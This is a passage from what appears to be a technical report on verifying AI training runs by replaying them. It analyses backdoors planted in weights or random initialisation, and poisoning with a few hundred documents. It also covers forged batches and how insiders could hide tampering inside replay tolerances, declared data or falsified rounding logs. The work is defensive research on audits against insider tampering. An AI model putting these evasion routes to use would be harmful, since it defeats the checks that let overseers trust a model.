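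The signature version adds a component to the network that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest. Only someone with the secret key can produce such an input. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the component from someone who reads the weights, and a replay of ordinary training would not produce it. They also prove that anyone can rebuild a network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent never changes it. A backdoor in such a network would survive further training, but an auditor would notice that the weights had stopped changing.

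In the random-features version, the attacker follows the declared training procedure on the declared data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer. These numbers look random to any efficient observer but contain a secret direction, which is the attacker's key. Adding the key to an input switches its classification, so anyone who sees one altered input and its original can recover the key. Bogdanov and colleagues add that, for the version based on lattice problems, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively.

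Their own backdoor also lies in the random first layer, but it lets the attacker change an input substantially while the model's output stays almost the same. This could help a prohibited image pass as a permitted one. They prove that no test can tell the altered network from an honest one with an advantage much above √(m/n), where n is the number of inputs and m the number of first-layer outputs. Advantage is the share of backdoored models that a test flags minus the share of clean ones, so 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tried the method on small pictures of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256. For those sizes √(m/n) is 0.57, so the theorem does little to rule out detection, and they leave a precise estimate to future work.

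None of these proofs covers a language model trained in the usual way. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the initial random weights could survive gradient descent on those weights. Bogdanov and colleagues describe other work that covers language models by using a cryptographic technique called obfuscation, but this approach is far from practical, and even models without a backdoor must contain obfuscated circuits.

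### Sparse PCA and the attack on pretrained classifiers

The result for pretrained classifiers is the closest to an auditor's problem, because it involves adding a small change to the weights of a trained network. It rests on a statistical problem called Sparse PCA detection. The task is to decide whether a table of random numbers with d columns is all independent noise, or whether its rows vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only k of the columns. This would be easy if the k columns were known, but trying every combination quickly becomes impossible, since there are about 10³⁸ of them for d = 512 and k = 22. Researchers widely believe that no efficient method works when the extra variation is small enough, because such a method would also solve another well-studied problem, finding a planted group of mutually connected points in a random network.

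Choudhary and colleagues alter selected groups of weights in the last layers by adding random noise and a varying amount of a hidden sparse direction to which the trigger is matched. They compare the result with a reference model that has the noise but not the hidden direction. They count the reference as clean because it made the same prediction as the original on 97% to almost 100% of test images. They prove that any efficient method for distinguishing the two models would also solve Sparse PCA. The advantage of every efficient method shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but the theorem doesn't give a rate, so it gives no figure for a particular network.

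They tested three architectures on three datasets, with ten random seeds for each combination.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
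| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 over the reference models. The best result was 0.5, which the UNICORN detector reached in two of the nine combinations. Another detector, FeatureRE, mostly flagged either every model or none.

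The experiments are weaker evidence for the theorem than they appear to be. ResNet-18 lost 8.5 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the noisy reference lost almost none. The threat model allows an observer to have ordinary test images, so the observer could often tell the two apart by measuring accuracy.

The sizes of the changes support the same conclusion. Let θ be the variance of the hidden part divided by the variance of the noise. The theorem requires θ to become small compared with k√(log d / t) as layers widen, where t is the number of altered columns in the weight matrix. For ResNet-18 with ten classes, d = 512, k = 22 and t = 10, so this expression is about 17. The reported values of θ are roughly 9,000 to 26,000, or 500 to 1,500 times as large. Choudhary and colleagues argue that θ does not grow faster than k across their networks, which is compatible with the requirement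 in the limit of very wide layers but doesn't establish any protection at the sizes they tested.

### What changes when the auditor has a replay

With θ that large, the hidden part of the ResNet-18 change was about four to seven times as long as the noise. An auditor who subtracted a clean copy would find ten nearly parallel columns, which the test for low rank would detect. Choudhary and colleagues did something similar for their own analysis, subtracting a copy with the same noise and recovering the hidden direction from the largest singular value. A replaying auditor would not have that noisy copy, but a hidden part this large would stand out without it.

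A more careful insider could choose a smaller θ, and then even an observer who knew the clean weights could not efficiently separate the hidden direction from the noise. The noisy reference behaves like a clean model, but the declared training would not have produced its weights. The auditor can still reject the checkpoint if its weights differ from the replay by more than rounding can explain, whether or not the noise hides anything.

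The noise would therefore have to fit inside the tolerance. Choudhary and colleagues scaled it to the spread of the weights and do not report its absolute size, but their measurements allow a rough estimate. In ResNet-18, the noise changed class scores by up to about 0.2 or 0.3 on 99% of images. Noise equal to the BF16 error for a single step, about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per weight, could change the scores that much only if the vectors entering the last layer had lengths in the hundreds of thousands, but lengths in the tens are more typical. The added noise was probably thousands of times larger than the error from one honest step, so a carefully calibrated tolerance for short segments would exclude it.

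The proof would apply more directly if honest replay error were itself independent bell-curve noise of equal size in every weight. An insider could then leave out the added noise, because rounding error would hide the direction, but the hidden change would have to be small. In the last layer of ResNet-18, even a change at the limit of θ = 17 would be less than a fifth as long as the honest error. If that error is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per weight, the change would be about 0.000003 long. The attack that Choudhary and colleagues tested used much larger noise and needed a hidden part several times longer than that noise.

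Repeating the change in the same direction would also give the auditor more data. Over 780 segments, the auditor could analyze 7,800 altered columns instead of 10, and the limit on θ would fall from about 17 to 0.6. If honest error is not independent noise, the proof does not apply, and the auditor might do better or worse than the proof implies.

Backdoors in the initial random numbers are much harder to detect by replay. If the auditor starts from the trainer's own initial weights, the replay reproduces the backdoor, and the leftover difference contains no trace of it. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point about any proof that training ran correctly, and list three remedies. The auditor can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that they came from the right distribution, or several servers can generate them jointly, so that one honest server is enough. The first is the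 simplest for an organisation that audits its own runs, but the numbers have to be supplied before training starts.

More encouragingly, Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that nobody can efficiently install a backdoor through the labels of training examples and also make its trigger rule computationally infeasible to reconstruct. Training on the poisoned examples teaches the model the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can learn it by repeating that training. The known cryptographic backdoors avoid this limit by using the weights or the random numbers, which a replay can check or an auditor can control. But the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, which an auditor may not have, and the theorem concerns reconstructing the rule rather than noticing that a backdoor exists.

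### Releasing the auditor's copy

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that defenders should concentrate on neutralising backdoors without first detecting them. Brief retraining on clean data does this unreliably. After 20 epochs of retraining, their backdoor still succeeded more than 99% of the time in the ConvNet and the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, although its success in ResNet-18 on SVHN fell from 80.4% to 3.1%. It is more dependable for an auditor with a replay to release the replayed weights and discard the trainer's. The released model then excludes any undeclared edit made to the trainer's weights during the replayed steps, however small or well disguised.

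How much tampering this removes depends on where the replay starts. If the auditor replays only the last segment, the copy starts from the trainer's previous checkpoint and keeps every edit already in it, so only edits made during the last segment disappear. This still helps against the GPU-dependent backdoors described earlier, which an insider would have to add at the very end, but it does little against a change built up over hundreds of segments.

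An unbroken replay starts from the initial weights and never loads a later checkpoint from the trainer. It removes all undeclared edits to the weights, and the auditor needs neither a tolerance nor a theory of honest error. But it requires a second full training run, which takes about as long as the original on similar hardware because each step depends on the one before. Ordinary segment checks can run in parallel on separate machines, since each starts from a saved checkpoint.

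An auditor can also replay only the last tenth of the run without a break and check earlier segments separately. This unbroken replay takes a tenth of the compute of a full one and removes every weight edit made during that period, when tampering is most likely to last. In both cases the auditor needs to examine the starting checkpoint, including the optimiser's running averages. A change to those averages would alter the weights in later steps, and a replay that loaded them would reproduce the effect.

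The released model will differ somewhat from the one the developer tested. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, repeating pretraining from the same seed noticeably changed which harmful prompts a model refused, so the developer would need to repeat safety tests on the auditor's copy. Replaying one short segment should produce a much smaller difference, and a shorter set of tests may be enough.

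Some influence from a tampered model can also survive an unbroken replay. In reinforcement learning, the auditor normally reuses the text that the trainer's model generated. If an insider had already altered that model, training on its text might pass some of the altered behaviour to the auditor's copy. The auditor could avoid this by generating new text, but then the two runs would no longer be comparable.

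Releasing the auditor's copy also gives the opportunity to tamper to the auditor's staff instead of the trainer's. Comparing the two copies would still reveal a large edit by either side, but a small edit by the auditor would now reach users. A second auditor could check the replay, or the organisation could run it on machines that no single person can alter.

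## Checking that the declared data produced the update

An insider can tamper without editing any weights, by training on undeclared examples and reporting a clean batch. When the auditor replays the step on the clean batch, the difference between the replayed and recorded updates includes both the effect of the swap and the replay error. Swapping a whole batch usually changes the update by far more than the replay error, but swapping one example in a large batch can change it by as little as that error. A few hundred documents spread over a run can be enough to plant a backdoor.

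### The size of a swap

Suppose a batch has b examples and the insider replaces m of them. With the plain gradient step described earlier, the other b − m examples contribute equally to both sides and cancel. Apart from replay error, the leftover difference is

v = (η / b) × (G_declared − G_actual)

where η is the learning rate, G_declared is the sum of the gradients of the m examples the insider left out, and G_actual is the same sum for the m examples that replaced them.

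Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, the batch has 1,000 examples, and the gradients of an original example and its replacement each have length 5 and are at right angles. Swapping one example then changes the update by about 0.00007. That is about 700 times the FP32 replay error for one step of VGGmini, but only about an eighth of the BF16 error. If the insider swaps 100 examples and their effects all point the same way, the change is 0.007, or 12 times the BF16 error. If the effects point in random directions, the change is about 0.0007, which is close to the BF16 error. Examples that teach the same trigger probably have partly aligned effects, so the actual change should lie between 0.0007 and 0.007.

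With Adam's usual settings, the newest batch supplies only a tenth of the running average of gradients. In the middle of a run, a swapped example therefore changes the current step less and the following steps more, so the auditor should compare the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights.

### The dispute over forged batches

Most research on this question concerns data forging, in which a trainer uses one batch and later finds another that would have produced nearly the same update. A trainer might do this to deny having used private or copyrighted data. An insider could do it to report a harmless batch in place of the one used.

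Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, proved that forged batches exist for any tolerance above zero, if the batches are large enough. Their proof uses the fact that averages over large batches vary little. If g is the result of a step on a random batch, μ is the average result over all batches and σ² is the total variance for a single example, then

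P(‖g − μ‖ ≥ ε) ≤ σ² / (bε²)

As b grows, almost every batch gives a result close to μ, so almost any batch can replace another. Making ε ten times smaller requires a batch 100 times larger for the same guarantee. Srivastava and colleagues cite this work as a reason not to rely on approximate weight comparisons.

The proof assumes that both batches come from the same data distribution, but poisoned examples do not. If a tenth of every batch trains a backdoor into the model, the average update shifts, and a larger batch does not reduce the shift. An insider who poisons batches heavily therefore gains little from the theorem. The effect of a single poisoned example does shrink as the batch grows, because it is divided by the batch size b.

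Thudi and colleagues also searched for forged batches in practice, using LeNet5 on images of handwritten digits. For batches of 1,000, the forged updates differed from the real ones by about 10⁻⁶, not counting any hardware error. When they could use only 1,000 of the training images, the difference stayed below 10⁻⁴. They left open how large a tolerance an auditor should allow.

Baluta (2023), in *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, takes the strict position described earlier, that the tolerance should be zero. Under that rule, forging one batch from another in the same training set becomes an algebra problem. Put the gradient of every training example in a column of a matrix G. A forgery exists only if

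Gz = 0

for some non-zero vector z whose entries are all −1, 0 or 1. An entry of 1 means that an example is only in the real batch, −1 that it is only in the forged batch, and 0 that it is in both or neither. If the numbers in G are whole multiples of a fixed unit, any solution must also work when only the last bit of each number is kept. A fast check on those last bits can therefore rule out every forgery at once.

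Baluta ran this check on 25 checkpoints of LeNet5, 25 of a small ResNet and five of a small VGG network, and ruled out forgery for all 55. According to *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), the conference paper on this work, the earlier method would have judged the same checkpoints forgeable. The two results don't conflict, because Baluta's check concerns exact matches and the earlier method concerns approximate ones. The exact result holds for fixed-point numbers, in which the order of addition doesn't matter, but real training uses floating-point numbers.

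Baluta also found that differences of only 10⁻¹⁴, caused by the order of addition, grew over five epochs until the models were clearly different, which is a good reason to doubt that two nearly equal updates are interchangeable. But rounding differences in an honest replay grow in the same way, so the growth does not help an auditor tell a forgery from an honest replay.

### How forged updates compare with replay error

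Suliman and colleagues ran the published forging methods on the same networks whose replay errors they had measured.

| Examples replaced | Number format | Forging error relative to the largest replay error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | FP32 or FP16 | At least 10,000 times |
| Whole batch | BF16 | About 100 times |
| One in 2,000 or one in 100 | FP32 or FP16 | From 10 to nearly 100,000 times |
| One in 100 | BF16 | About the same, or 10 times |

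The whole-batch results are reassuring for an auditor who has calibrated carefully. But they imply an error of at least 10⁻⁴ for LeNet in FP32, which is 10,000 times its replay error of 10⁻⁸, and this is hard to reconcile with the 10⁻⁶ that Thudi and colleagues reported. Suliman and colleagues also measured an error of 10⁻⁶ between honest runs on two types of GPU with deterministic settings, so an auditor whose GPU differs from the trainer's might have to accept a forgery that small.

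The single-example results varied with the model's loss on the example. When the model already predicts an example well, its gradient is small, and replacing it with another well-predicted example hardly changes the update. Early in training, or when the loss on an example is high, the gradient is larger, and it is harder to find a replacement that produces nearly the same update. This should help an auditor looking for backdoors, because a poisoned example must have a high loss at first for the model to learn anything from it. Its effect should become easy to hide only once the model has largely learned the backdoor.

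Forgers could do better by inventing examples than by searching existing data. Suliman and colleagues proved that in a fully connected network, infinitely many altered batches give exactly the same gradient if

db > d₁(d + b)

where d is the number of input values per example and d₁ is the width of the first hidden layer. For 32 digit images of 784 pixels and a hidden layer of eight units, the left side is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528, so such batches exist. With a hidden layer of 100 units, the right side rises to 81,600 and the proof no longer applies. The example they constructed had an error of about 10⁻⁷, but the method does not guarantee valid pixel values. They conjecture that finding a forged batch made of valid images may be computationally infeasible.

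*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) gives a more general reason for optimism. It proves that the volume of possible examples whose gradients match a target to within ε shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where r is roughly the number of directions in which changing an example barely affects its gradient. If d − r is 100, making ε ten times smaller shrinks this bound by a factor of 10⁵⁰. A forger would therefore need very unusual examples, which the paper suggests statistical tests on the reported batches could detect. But the theorem describes how rarely a random example would work. A forger would search deliberately, and could still find a matching example easily if following gradients leads to one.

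### Committing to the data order

The auditor can make forging much harder by fixing the batches in advance. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) does this with a hash function, which turns any file into a short number that changes unpredictably if the file changes at all. The trainer hashes every example in the dataset, then hashes those results together with a freely chosen 32-bit number. The result seeds both the initial weights and the data order. Changing one bit of one example gives a completely different order, so the trainer can't pick substitutes later without invalidating the rest of the run.

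Once a commitment fixes the declared batch, an undeclared batch that produces exactly the declared update also produces the honest weights. The swap could still violate somebody's privacy, but it could not plant anything in the model. Any harm the undeclared examples do to the model must appear in the leftover difference, which the auditor can test as described in the previous section. Without a commitment, the insider could choose a declared batch to fit a harmful update and leave almost no difference.

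A 32-bit seed lets honest trainers repeat an experiment with different data orders and initial weights, but it also gives an insider about four billion combinations to choose from. An auditor can remove this freedom by supplying the seed. The auditor should also fix the batch size, since *zkUnlearner* (2025) points out that a forged batch need not contain as many examples as the original. The scheme does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the data don't exist before training starts.

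Choi and colleagues add a cheap test for whether the trainer used the declared data at all. A language model's loss on a piece of text is unusually low just after training on it, then gradually rises again. For an example d and weights W, they define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

For declared data, this measure should peak at the first checkpoint after the segment that contains d. This pattern appeared in GPT-2 with 124 million weights and in models of up to a billion weights. Testing 1% of the data was enough to expose invented checkpoints and skipped examples, and the new tests use an estimated 1.3% of the original training compute.

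Undeclared additions are harder to detect because the auditor has no copy of the extra examples to test. In one GPT-2 experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added data to a single 1,000-step segment, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% more in the form of computer code. The memorisation test detected neither addition. The weights moved unusually far during the segment, which would lead an auditor to replay it, and the replay revealed both additions. A smaller addition might not move the weights far enough to prompt a replay, and an insider could also drop some declared examples to compensate. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or small edits to the weights.

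### Replaying only the last layers

If any step might contain a few undeclared examples, an auditor would ideally replay every step. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Proof-of-Training-Steps to reduce the computation. The auditor loads the checkpoint from before the step, runs the declared batch through the whole model, and updates only the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. The auditor then compares that layer with the trainer's.

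Over a single step, this works because the output layer's gradient depends on the weights before the step, which the trainer and auditor share. The auditor can skip the gradients of the earlier layers, which take much of the computing time. On Falcon3-1B, the check took about a third as long as a training step. The check becomes less reliable over several steps, because the trainer's earlier layers change while the auditor's stay frozen.

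Seddik and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights with two kinds of backdoor. One made the model refuse ordinary requests that contained a trigger, and the other made it comply with harmful requests. For the first kind, the table shows how often the model refused requests with the trigger, followed in brackets by its refusal rate without the trigger. The last column gives the smallest share of poisoned examples at which the output layer was noticeably further from the auditor's than in an honest run.

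| Model | 10% poisoned | 25% poisoned | 50% poisoned | Noticeable shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56% (8%) | 88% (32%) | 82% (59%) | 50% |
| Falcon3-1B | 43% (11%) | 70% (15%) | 73% (11%) | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16% (6%) | 69% (22%) | 82% (62%) | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25% (9%) | 84% (46%) | 89% (66%) | 10% |

The Llama result is a serious weakness. Its backdoor worked well with 25% of the batch poisoned, but the output layer showed no clear sign of it until 50%. At that level the model also refused most requests without the trigger, so anyone using it would have noticed. Replaying up to five more layers made the smaller shares of poisoned data detectable. The attack that produced harmful answers was less effective. With 10% of the batch poisoned, it succeeded on at most 18% of triggered requests, and in Llama the rate of harmful answers was almost as high without the trigger.

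Hidden extra steps were easier to detect. In tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the trainer declared one step but secretly ran up to three more on poisoned batches. Three hidden steps produced more than three times the distance of a single poisoned step.

These results may not carry over to the middle of a long run. The tests used a version of Adam and seem to have restarted it for each step. On its first step, Adam moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, and the gradient determines only whether the weight goes up or down. A slight change in the gradient can then reverse the direction in which many weights move, which makes a few poisoned examples more visible than they would be later.

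The method also requires the trainer and auditor to use identical hardware, so Seddik and colleagues did not test whether the shift at 10% would stand out from the larger replay error between different GPUs. Checking the last layers would also miss a direct edit to an earlier layer, because the output layer would still match in that step and later replays would start from the edited checkpoint. An auditor who uses this method for most steps should still replay the whole model for some.

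### How few documents are enough

An insider may need far fewer poisoned examples than these tests used. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. The documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, the attack worked with 250 documents but not with 100, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

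For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. The smaller addition that Choi and colleagues tested was about 25 million tokens in one segment, almost 60 times as many. All 250 documents would fit in one of their batches.

The documents would be even harder to detect if they were spread over a run. If each batch held 2 million tokens (a made-up figure), the 13-billion-weight model would train for 130,000 steps, and about one step in 520 would contain a poisoned document. That document would make up less than 0.1% of its batch, which is less than a hundredth of the smallest share that Seddik and colleagues tested. Suliman and colleagues found that when one example in a large batch is swapped, as here, BF16 replay error could be as large as the effect of the swap. An auditor who replays only some of the steps may also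 miss every poisoned one.

Concentrating the poison doesn't seem to help an insider. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training of a 6.9-billion-weight model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The model needed more poisoned examples when they made up a larger share of each batch. They suspect the model needs a certain number of separate training steps to learn the backdoor, so auditors should not expect poison to arrive in a few conspicuous batches.

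Poison from early in a run may fade, since further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. A secret loyalty might also take many more examples to teach than a simple behaviour like producing gibberish. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger, they similarly found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

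None of these experiments included a replay. To test whether a replay would reveal 250 undeclared documents, researchers could repeat the smallest training run, leave the poisoned documents out of the declared data, and compare each affected step with replays on several types of GPU. The 600-million-parameter model would be large enough, since poisoning it took as many documents as poisoning the larger models.

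### Harmful data or code in the declared recipe

An insider doesn't need to hide tampering within the replay error if the 250 poisoned documents are in the declared dataset. The auditor then trains on them too and reproduces the backdoor. The weights match as closely as in any honest replay, and in an exact replay every bit would match. Seddik and colleagues acknowledge that their check fails when the trainer truthfully reports the recipe. A hash of the dataset doesn't help either, since it shows only that the files haven't changed.

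Poisoned documents in the declared data may be hard to find by reading it. If ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, 260 billion tokens make up about 155 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to read about 1.9 million. The insider could also claim not to have known about the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues note that much training data comes from the public web, where outsiders can plant text, and that outside contractors often supply data for fine-tuning.

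Declared code can be harmful in the same way. A data-loading script could insert a trigger into some examples, or the loss function could reward a particular behaviour, and the auditor's replay would run the same code. The order of harmless data can also matter. Thudi and colleagues describe earlier work in which an attacker made a model learn behaviours that were not in its training data by choosing the order of ordinary examples. Replaying the declared order would reproduce the effect, but deriving the order from a hash would prevent most of it.

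The auditor therefore has to review the data and code as well as replay them, and should run the replay on the exact files that the reviewers approved. Declaring the poison is risky for the insider because it leaves evidence in the record. If someone later notices a suspicious trigger, investigators can search the declared data for it, remove the documents that contain it and retrain to see whether the behaviour disappears.

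## Removing the tolerance by replaying exactly

An insider can hide an edit to the weights only if the auditor accepts small mismatches. If an honest replay reproduces every bit of the original run, the auditor can set the tolerance to zero, and changing one bit of one weight is enough to fail the check. The auditor can then compare short hashes of the two sets of weights, without having to calibrate a tolerance, choose a distance measure or analyse the leftover difference. An exact match does not rule out poisoned documents in the declared data.

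An auditor can get an exact match in three ways, even though different machines round differently. The auditor can use the trainer's type of hardware and the same software, reproduce the trainer's rounding on other hardware, or have the trainer use software that fixes the order of arithmetic on every machine. Matching the hardware adds the least overhead and may lengthen training by less than 10%. Fixing the order lets an auditor use almost any computer, but it made one language model about five times slower to train.

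### Using the same hardware and software

*EigenAI* (Ribeiro Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) tested exact repetition for a system that checks text generated by a language model. Two machines with H100 GPUs answered 1,000 prompts, and the researchers compared hashes of the prompts, the output tokens and their scores. Every hash matched across 10,000 runs, and changing the number of GPUs made no difference. When they compared an A100 with an H100, no hashes matched, although the scores differed by only about 10⁻⁷.

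The researchers kept the GPU model, the driver, the version of CUDA (NVIDIA's programming software) and the exact software package the same. They seeded every random choice and switched off autotuning and atomic additions. Their deterministic multiplication routines still ran at 95% to 98% of the speed of NVIDIA's own. Some mismatches during testing came from faulty memory, and turning on error correction stopped them. An auditor who allows no mismatch should therefore expect an honest run to fail occasionally because of a hardware fault.

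Training is harder to repeat exactly than text generation because it also calculates gradients and averages them across GPUs. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that deterministic settings added 1.6% to 8.2% to the training time of a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100s. That would add $1.6 million to $8.2 million to the cost of a $100 million training run. Most of the extra time is spent on the gradients of attention, which take 23% to 82% longer to compute deterministically. The slowdown grows with the length of the text, so it may be larger for models trained on long documents.

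Many large models also use tensor parallelism, which splits each weight matrix across several GPUs and adds up their partial results within every layer. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the fast routine for this addition is not deterministic for messages above 128 MB, and the deterministic alternatives reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%. They propose writing a special routine for the addition. The 1.6% to 8.2% figure comes from a setup without tensor parallelism, so it may understate the slowdown for a frontier model.

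To use this route, the auditor needs several things:

- **The same GPU model, usually in the same number and layout.** The text-generation result for different numbers of GPUs doesn't carry over to training, where the layout affects the order in which the cluster adds gradients.
- **The same driver, libraries and compiled code.** The auditor should build the software from reviewed source files, since a ready-made package from the trainer could contain the tampering.
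- **Complete checkpoints.** These must include the FP32 master weights, the optimiser's running averages, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generators.
- **Deterministic settings from the start of the run.** If the original run used atomic additions, their order depended on timing, and the auditor cannot recover it afterwards.
- **Machines that the trainer's staff cannot alter.** Borrowing the training cluster for an hour would solve the hardware problem, but the people under audit may control that cluster.

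DeepSeek-V4's training software and Megatron-LM are both designed for exact repeatability and may already meet many of these conditions. A developer with such software could begin exact audits of its own runs by setting aside some of its machines.

Exact repetition would also help with reinforcement learning, where the auditor normally has to accept the text that the trainer's model generated. If text generation is repeatable, the auditor can regenerate a sample from the trainer's checkpoint and confirm that the saved text came from that model. The trainer would have to use generation software whose results don't depend on which other prompts are in the batch, as Ribeiro Alves and colleagues did.

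### Logging the trainer's rounding

An auditor with a different type of GPU can still get an exact match if the trainer records enough about how the original run rounded. Srivastava and colleagues developed this method for two parties with different NVIDIA GPUs.

1. Both parties do each layer's calculation in FP64, which keeps 52 digits after the binary point instead of FP32's 23. Their results usually differ only in the last few digits.
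2. After each layer, they round the results to the nearest FP32 value. They do this in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, and in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. Rounding nearly always removes the difference.
3. If a result lies near the halfway point between two FP32 values, a tiny difference can make one party round up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs "up" or "down" for results near a halfway point, and "ignore" for all others.
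4. During the replay, the auditor compares each rounding with the log. Where they disagree, the auditor rounds in the logged direction.

Suppose neighbouring FP32 values are 1, 2 and 3. The trainer gets 1.4999, rounds it to 1 and logs "down". The auditor gets 1.5001, which would round to 2, but follows the log and rounds to 1. Without the "ignore" entries, a trainer that got 1.9999 would round it to 2 and log "up", and an auditor that got 2.0001 would follow the log and wrongly round up to 3.

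Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on the ResNet-50 and GPT-2 runs and the three GPU types described earlier. Every pair of GPU types produced identical weights. When they rounded from FP64 to FP32 without a log, the models diverged. The table shows the resources needed for one training step.

| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's corrections, forward pass | 15 | 2 |
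| Auditor's corrections, backward pass | 10 | 19 |
| Log with one byte per result | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log after compression | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |

The trainer's steps took 17% longer for ResNet-50 and 38% longer for GPT-2, and the auditor's took 29% and 69% longer. These percentages may leave out the largest slowdown, from calculating in FP64. GPUs such as the A40 and RTX 2080 Ti run FP64 at a small fraction of their FP32 speed, and Srivastava and colleagues do not give the baseline's number format. The baseline took 24 seconds for a ResNet-50 step on 64 small images, which normally takes well under a second. This suggests either that the baseline already used FP64 or that the prototype was very slow for other reasons.

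The log is also large, although the auditor uses fewer than one in a million of its entries. It would fill about 7.5 TB over the 78,200 steps of the ResNet-50 run. The GPT-2 log takes up about 39 KB per training token. At that rate, a run on 400 billion tokens would produce about 16,000 TB, and a larger model would probably need more per token. A trainer who keeps the original GPUs could probably avoid storing the whole log by rerunning only the segments the auditor chooses and logging those.

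Coarser rounding reduces the number of corrections. When Srivastava and colleagues discarded the last five binary digits of each FP32 value, the auditor needed no corrections in either task. This suggests that a much smaller log might be enough, although a rare case that needs a correction could still arise in a longer run. The coarser rounding had little effect on the models' performance but slowed training.

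*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) objects that nothing guarantees that differences between GPUs stay within the extra digits. Measurements by Srivastava and colleagues support this concern. Their threshold for convolutions seems to imply that two GPUs sometimes rounded a result differently even when its distance from the halfway point was almost a fifth of the gap between neighbouring FP32 values. This can happen when large numbers nearly cancel and leave a small result with a relatively large error. The method still worked in every test, but an auditor would need to measure the thresholds again for new hardware or new kinds of layer.

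### Whether a trainer could exploit the rounding log

The auditor follows the log, so an insider could try to steer the model by logging false rounding directions. Srivastava and colleagues consider a trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use. The trainer could find n results near a halfway point, where the auditor would accept either direction, and choose among the 2ⁿ models that the combinations of directions would produce.

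They argue that this would not let the trainer plant a backdoor of their choice, because all of these models come from the declared data and settings. They add that n is small, and that changing the GPU type moves the weights far less than changing the data order does. A client who would accept any data order should therefore accept any of these models. But they acknowledge that more research is needed on what a trainer could achieve by manipulating the log.

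The argument about declared data is convincing for backdoors. A trainer who tries a million combinations can find a property that appears by chance in about one honest model in a million, but a working backdoor with a chosen trigger is surely much rarer than that. Other unwanted properties are more common. For example, the same-seed copies that Chang and colleagues trained varied in their refusals of harmful prompts, so an insider could produce many versions and keep one that happens to answer a particular prompt.

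Even a small number of corrections leaves an insider many options. The 21 to 25 corrections in a single step allow between 2 million and 34 million combinations, and a 100-step segment has more than 2,000 decisions to vary. The main limit is how many versions the insider can train and test. An insider who can choose the seed can search for a useful version in a similar way, even without a rounding log.

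A more serious weakness is that the published algorithm relies on the trainer to log honestly. Srivastava and colleagues say the auditor copies the trainer's rounding only near halfway points, but their algorithm copies any logged direction that disagrees with the auditor's own rounding, without checking whether the auditor's result is near a halfway point. A false log could therefore shift millions of results per step, each by up to one FP32 gap. Honest rounding errors are about the same size but mostly cancel, whereas an insider could choose errors that push the weights in one direction.

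Two checks would remove most of this freedom. First, the auditor can refuse to copy a rounding direction unless the auditor's own result is close enough to a halfway point, using the thresholds that Srivastava and colleagues measured. This works well for normalisation layers, where only about 0.2% of results would qualify, but in convolutions about 39% would. The auditor should also count the corrections and investigate any step with far more than the usual 20 to 25. With both checks, the insider would control at most a few dozen roundings per step. Researchers could measure how far that many deliberate roundings can move the weights over a segment and compare that distance with the size of the smallest known backdoors.

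### Imitating the GPU on another processor

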